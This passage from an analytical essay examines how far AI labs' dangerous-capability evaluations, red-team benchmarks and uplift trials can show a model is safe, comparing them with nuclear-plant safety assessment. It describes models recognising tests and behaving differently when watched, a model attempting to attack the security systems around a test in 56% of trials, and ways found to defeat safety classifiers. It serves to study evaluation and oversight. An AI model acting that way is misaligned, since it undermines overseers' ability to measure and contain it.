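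If the rule covers only realistic possibilities, the burden of proof shifts as evidence accumulates. When a model fails even simple biology tasks, anyone who wants stronger safeguards has to give a reason. Once a model does well on tasks that resemble the dangerous work, the developer has to either show that it still falls short of the threshold or add the safeguards. Anthropic expected this shift when it released Sonnet 3.7, acknowledging a "very real possibility" that its next models would need more protection.

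The company still has to decide how strong the evidence must be. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg, quotes Anthropic's statement that "clearly ruling out" the risk was not possible for Opus 4. Anthropic later wrote in *Frontier Red Team* that it could no longer "confidently" rule it out. Neither "clearly" nor "confidently" is tied to a stated confidence level. Rudner argued that the confidence needed to accept a scientific hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be, and here the company that wants to release the model chooses the level.

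In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for the ability to do AI research and development. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

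Observed weaknesses make a better case for safety than a lack of evidence of danger. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) gave such weaknesses as a reason for judging that the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below that threshold, and these limited how far it could replace scarce human experts. The argument will no longer hold once a model overcomes these weaknesses.

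Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous ability, it has to argue that its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes this argument for Astra, which was released on 3 September. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse 8.5% of the requests, so the safety argument depends on other safeguards, such as classifiers, to catch them. OpenAI needs evidence that these safeguards do not miss the same requests as the model, just as the plant's assessor needed evidence that one controller would work when the other failed.

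### How much a clean set of tests can show

Suppose testers send a model hundreds of dangerous requests and it never gives a harmful answer. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much this should reassure them. Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds of elevated versus acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget.

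Let p₁ be the chance of a harmful answer to each request if the risk is elevated, and p₀ the chance if it is acceptable. If n independent requests produce no harmful answers, the odds that the risk is elevated are multiplied by

[(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]^n

For a fixed list of requests, no result is better evidence of safety than a clean one. So when n is the largest number of requests the testers can run, the formula gives the most reassurance they can get from the test.

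Kaur's main example uses AdvBench, a public list of 520 requests. Suppose a model with elevated risk gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000, and one with acceptable risk to 1 in 2,000. After a clean result, the odds of elevated risk are multiplied by

(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

An assessor who began with even odds would still think there was a 44% chance of elevated risk after a clean result. If the model gave one harmful answer, the odds would be multiplied by 1.54 and the chance would rise to 61%. How much a clean result can reassure her depends on which two rates she compares, but a more favourable comparison doesn't help much. If the alternative were a model that never gave a harmful answer, a clean result would still leave a 37% chance of elevated risk.

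The same 520 requests are much more informative about common harms. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by about 0.07, reducing an even chance to about 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur also calculates that, at these rates, a clean result provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful answer. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with the higher rate would give about five harmful answers on average.

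For rare harms, lengthening the list of requests soon becomes impractical. If the rate to be excluded is below about 1 in 72,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, a clean result on 100,000 requests reduces the odds of elevated risk by less than half. Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence about such harms.

How far the odds have to fall depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the odds start even, a clean result has to divide them by 100. Assuming again that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, this takes 915 requests if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

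These figures hold only if the requests are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request. If similar requests come in groups of 25 and the results within each group are only modestly correlated, 520 requests may provide as much evidence as about 150 independent ones.

Skilled red-teamers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of requests. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against a dangerous model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. At the rates in the AdvBench example, a fixed list would need about 4,400 requests to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against either kind of model, its failure is no evidence. To find out whether the test is severe, testers therefore need to try their methods on a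 model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions. The calculations show how much evidence a clean result would provide at a given harm rate, but they do not establish that rate for any real model.

### A laboratory trial that found no significant difference

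Someone with a written plan for a weapon may still be unable to make it, and Ho and Berg ask whether the kind of tests developers use measure the real danger. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial that came closer to measuring that danger. They had 153 novices attempt a series of biological laboratory tasks, some with the help of AI models and others with only the internet. Of the 77 novices with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with 5 of the 76 others (6.6%).

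Only nine people in the trial succeeded. If AI really doubled a novice's chance of success, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a 1 in 3 chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The result is therefore only weak evidence against an effect that many people would consider serious.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is wide enough that AI could have lowered the novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

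An assessor cannot use this trial to rule out a significant increase in danger. Her doubt is realistic because the trial's best estimate is an increase. The trial is evidence against very large effects, such as a tenfold improvement, for similar people using similar models. But the participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial provides less evidence about later, more capable ones.

### Tests that do not resemble use

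The plant's engineers could make their tests representative by copying the conditions of past demands. This is harder when some users want the system to fail. An attacker, unlike pressure in a reactor, searches for the system's weakest part and can repeat a successful method or share it with others. A model's failure rate on a random sample of requests is therefore a poor guide to whether a determined attacker will succeed. By the time it released Opus 4, Anthropic had learned from paid outside researchers and other testers of a small number of ways that might defeat its classifiers. The company reported that it had found effective remedies, but the discoveries still make it a realistic possibility that other ways remain.

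Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 requests from real users. The benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' requests. The benchmarks are therefore poor samples of ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to check this against.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Assessors of AI models have grounds to consider this possibility, whereas the plant's assessor could dismiss the idea of a controller that fails only when no engineers are watching, because nothing about the plant suggested it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews developers' safety documents, found that Google's newest model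 recognised tests much more often, though in *Gemini 4 Argon* he considered it unclear how much this affected the results. He also noted that Google, in its own summary, could not rule out that the model had reached several of its danger thresholds.

The possibility that a model behaves well only during tests weakens some good results. OpenAI gave its models very hard cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. If there had been 100 tests, Astra's result would put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on its rate of attempts under those conditions. But a model that behaved well only when tested would have produced the same result, so more tests of the same kind could not rule that out. OpenAI also monitors Astra in ordinary use, and that evidence depends less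 on how convincing the tests are.

Even two products built on the same model can give different results. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a product for approved biology laboratories, has the same weights (the internal numbers that training produced) as GPT-6 Astra. On a test of knowledge about biological risks, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, because a refusal may hide knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85% on that measure, above the 80% that the company takes as an indication of high capability. Its unadjusted score was just below 80%.

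Developers also change their safeguards while outsiders are testing a model. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological dangers, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early version without the outer layer of safeguards rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection, not the complete product. Still, results for the first version would not have held for the second, and a later change could bring the weakness back.

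Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A similar judgement about an AI model would cover one version, with one set of safeguards, for a stated use.
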